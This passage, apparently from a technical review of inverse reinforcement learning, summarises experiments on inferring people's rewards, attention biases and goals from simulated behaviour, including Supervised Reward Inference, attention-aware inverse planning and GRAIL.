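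The demonstrators were all simulated. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner earned when it used the inferred rewards.

| What the learner assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrators | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
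| Same planner on every map, with most rewards known | 89.5% |
| Same planner on every map, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Same planner on every map, and nothing else | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row was useless at inferring rewards but predicted behaviour very well. On new maps, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started near optimal. We would expect this from Christiano's argument.

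Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic about learned planners, because the network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, while the learned planners achieved about 87%. But the exact planner achieved only 8.7% when the same demonstrator chose noisily, so it was better only when its assumptions roughly held.

The assumption that we know a person's rewards is easier to check than the assumption that they act nearly optimally. We can pay people to complete a task, though they may also want to finish quickly or impress the experimenter. We can't tell whether someone acts nearly optimally unless we already know their rewards.

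### Learning rewards directly from behaviour

*Supervised Reward Inference*, first released in February 2025, learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. The training data cover many tasks, each with recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their rewards. One neural network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. On Shah and colleagues' maps, this method came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator and did at least as well as their learner with known rewards. The imprecise planning that worried them was therefore a weakness of their method that other ways of learning from known rewards can avoid.

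To see how this removes the ambiguity, suppose the training data include 100 drivers who always take the coin. Eighty of them value a delivery at 9, so they are making a mistake, and the other 20 value it at 4. When the learner sees a new driver take the coin, its best guess of what a delivery is worth to that driver is the average, 8. That makes the road worth 7 and the coin 5, so the learner sends the van down the road, which is right for four in five drivers, even though every driver it has seen took the coin.

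*Supervised Reward Inference* proves that the method converges on this kind of average as the data grow, and that the resulting policies achieve the highest average reward the observed behaviour allows. The proof assumes a sufficiently flexible model, perfect training, and new people who resemble those in the training data. If a delivery is worth 9 to only 20 of the next 100 coin drivers, the correct average is 5 and the coin is the better choice. But the learner will still guess 8, because these drivers' behaviour looks the same as that of the drivers in the training data.

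The main experiments used simulated robot arms that had to reach a point or move an object to it. Some demonstrations were very noisy, some headed for the wrong place and some circled around it. In others, the arm gestured towards the goal without picking up the object. The learner normally had 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. The score was 1 if the trained robot reached the goal and 0 if it ended up no closer than it began.

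A robot that learned from gestures alone scored an average of 0.822 on the object-moving task, compared with 0.903 for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less. Large but consistent errors did less harm than noise, because the learner could discover the pattern and reverse it. For example, if an arm always moves towards the mirror image of its goal, the learner can still work out where the goal is.

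The method needs a lot of labelled data for difficult tasks. With demonstrations that circled the wrong place, cutting the number of training tasks from 1,280 to 80 lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.50 for moving objects, but only from 0.93 to 0.81 for reaching a point. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the learner sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without achieving the goal.

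All the demonstrators were again simulated. A developer could test the method on real people using further tasks with known rewards, but the results might not carry over to other tasks, which is also a problem for limits on regret. For example, someone who plans carefully for small payments in a laboratory may plan badly for their own retirement.

### Estimating what people notice

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues assume that the rewards are known and infer a bias. In their model, a driver notices only some of the objects ahead and plans as if the others weren't there. The driver is more likely to notice a set of objects if the set is small and leads to a good plan. Drivers also differ in which kinds of object they tend to notice or ignore.

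In a small grid world, a driver gets a reward of 100 for reaching a goal, a penalty of 100 for hitting a parked car and a penalty of 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and estimated each driver's biases from 125 trips. The estimates were fairly accurate for ice and cones, but less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers tend to notice one whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their behaviour.

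They also tried to explain one simulated driver's behaviour without assuming any limit on attention. This driver tended to ignore ice and crossed two icy patches about equally often. They fitted an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning model that could add a reward for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount factor. Even the best fit was too noisy and largely avoided one of the patches. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which allows any reward function. When we restrict the possible rewards, some behaviour no longer fits any of them, which makes a bias detectable.

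A larger experiment used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. A program drove one car while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, and it noticed only one of them at a time. From 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, Banerjee and colleagues could recover three biases that determined which vehicles the driver noticed. They tested this on 215 simulated drivers, but not on people.

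Eye tracking could partly check what real drivers notice, though people can look at something without taking it in. The assumption that rewards are known is harder to check. A driver who crosses ice may not have noticed it, or may be in enough of a hurry to accept the risk. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

### Recognising goals without explaining mistakes

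Sometimes it is enough to know which of a few goals someone is pursuing. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate policy for each possible goal to imitate recorded behaviour directed at that goal. It then compares the start of a new journey with what each policy would do and chooses the goal whose policy matches best.

For example, someone might be able to walk to a grocery shop by going either north first or east first. Both routes are equally short, but this person always goes north, through a park. If they set off east one day, they are probably going to work instead. A method that assumes only that people take the shortest route can't be used to infer this, because going east is also a sensible way to begin a trip to the shop.

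The table gives results from a small grid world. A score of 1 means the method identified every goal correctly. The comparison method, GRAQL, learns a separate policy for each goal by trial and error and ignores people's habits. The last column gives the range for three versions of GRAIL that use different imitation methods.

| Behaviour | Possible goals | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
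| Shortest path, with a habitual route | 2 | 20–40% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 |
| Unnecessary turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.53–0.80 |
| Unnecessary turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42–0.47 |
| Unnecessary turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Shortest path | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79–0.92 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the habitual routes to the two goals start in different directions. It still shows that a consistent habit can help an observer who has seen it before. GRAQL did better in some of the easier cases with two goals. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and all the habits and errors were artificial.

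Elhadad and colleagues avoid the ambiguity between goals and mistakes by using recordings labelled with the person's goal and assuming that every new journey has one of those goals. We could often check this last assumption by asking people where they were going, but the method can't recognise a destination that isn't among the labelled goals. They also assume that people keep their habits.

Correctly inferring a person's destination still doesn't show whether their route reflects a goal or a mistake. If someone always walks to the shop through the park, GRAIL can learn to recognise where they are going. That is enough for a robot sent to fetch the groceries, but a car that offers the person a lift would also need to infer whether they enjoy the park or have never noticed the other route.
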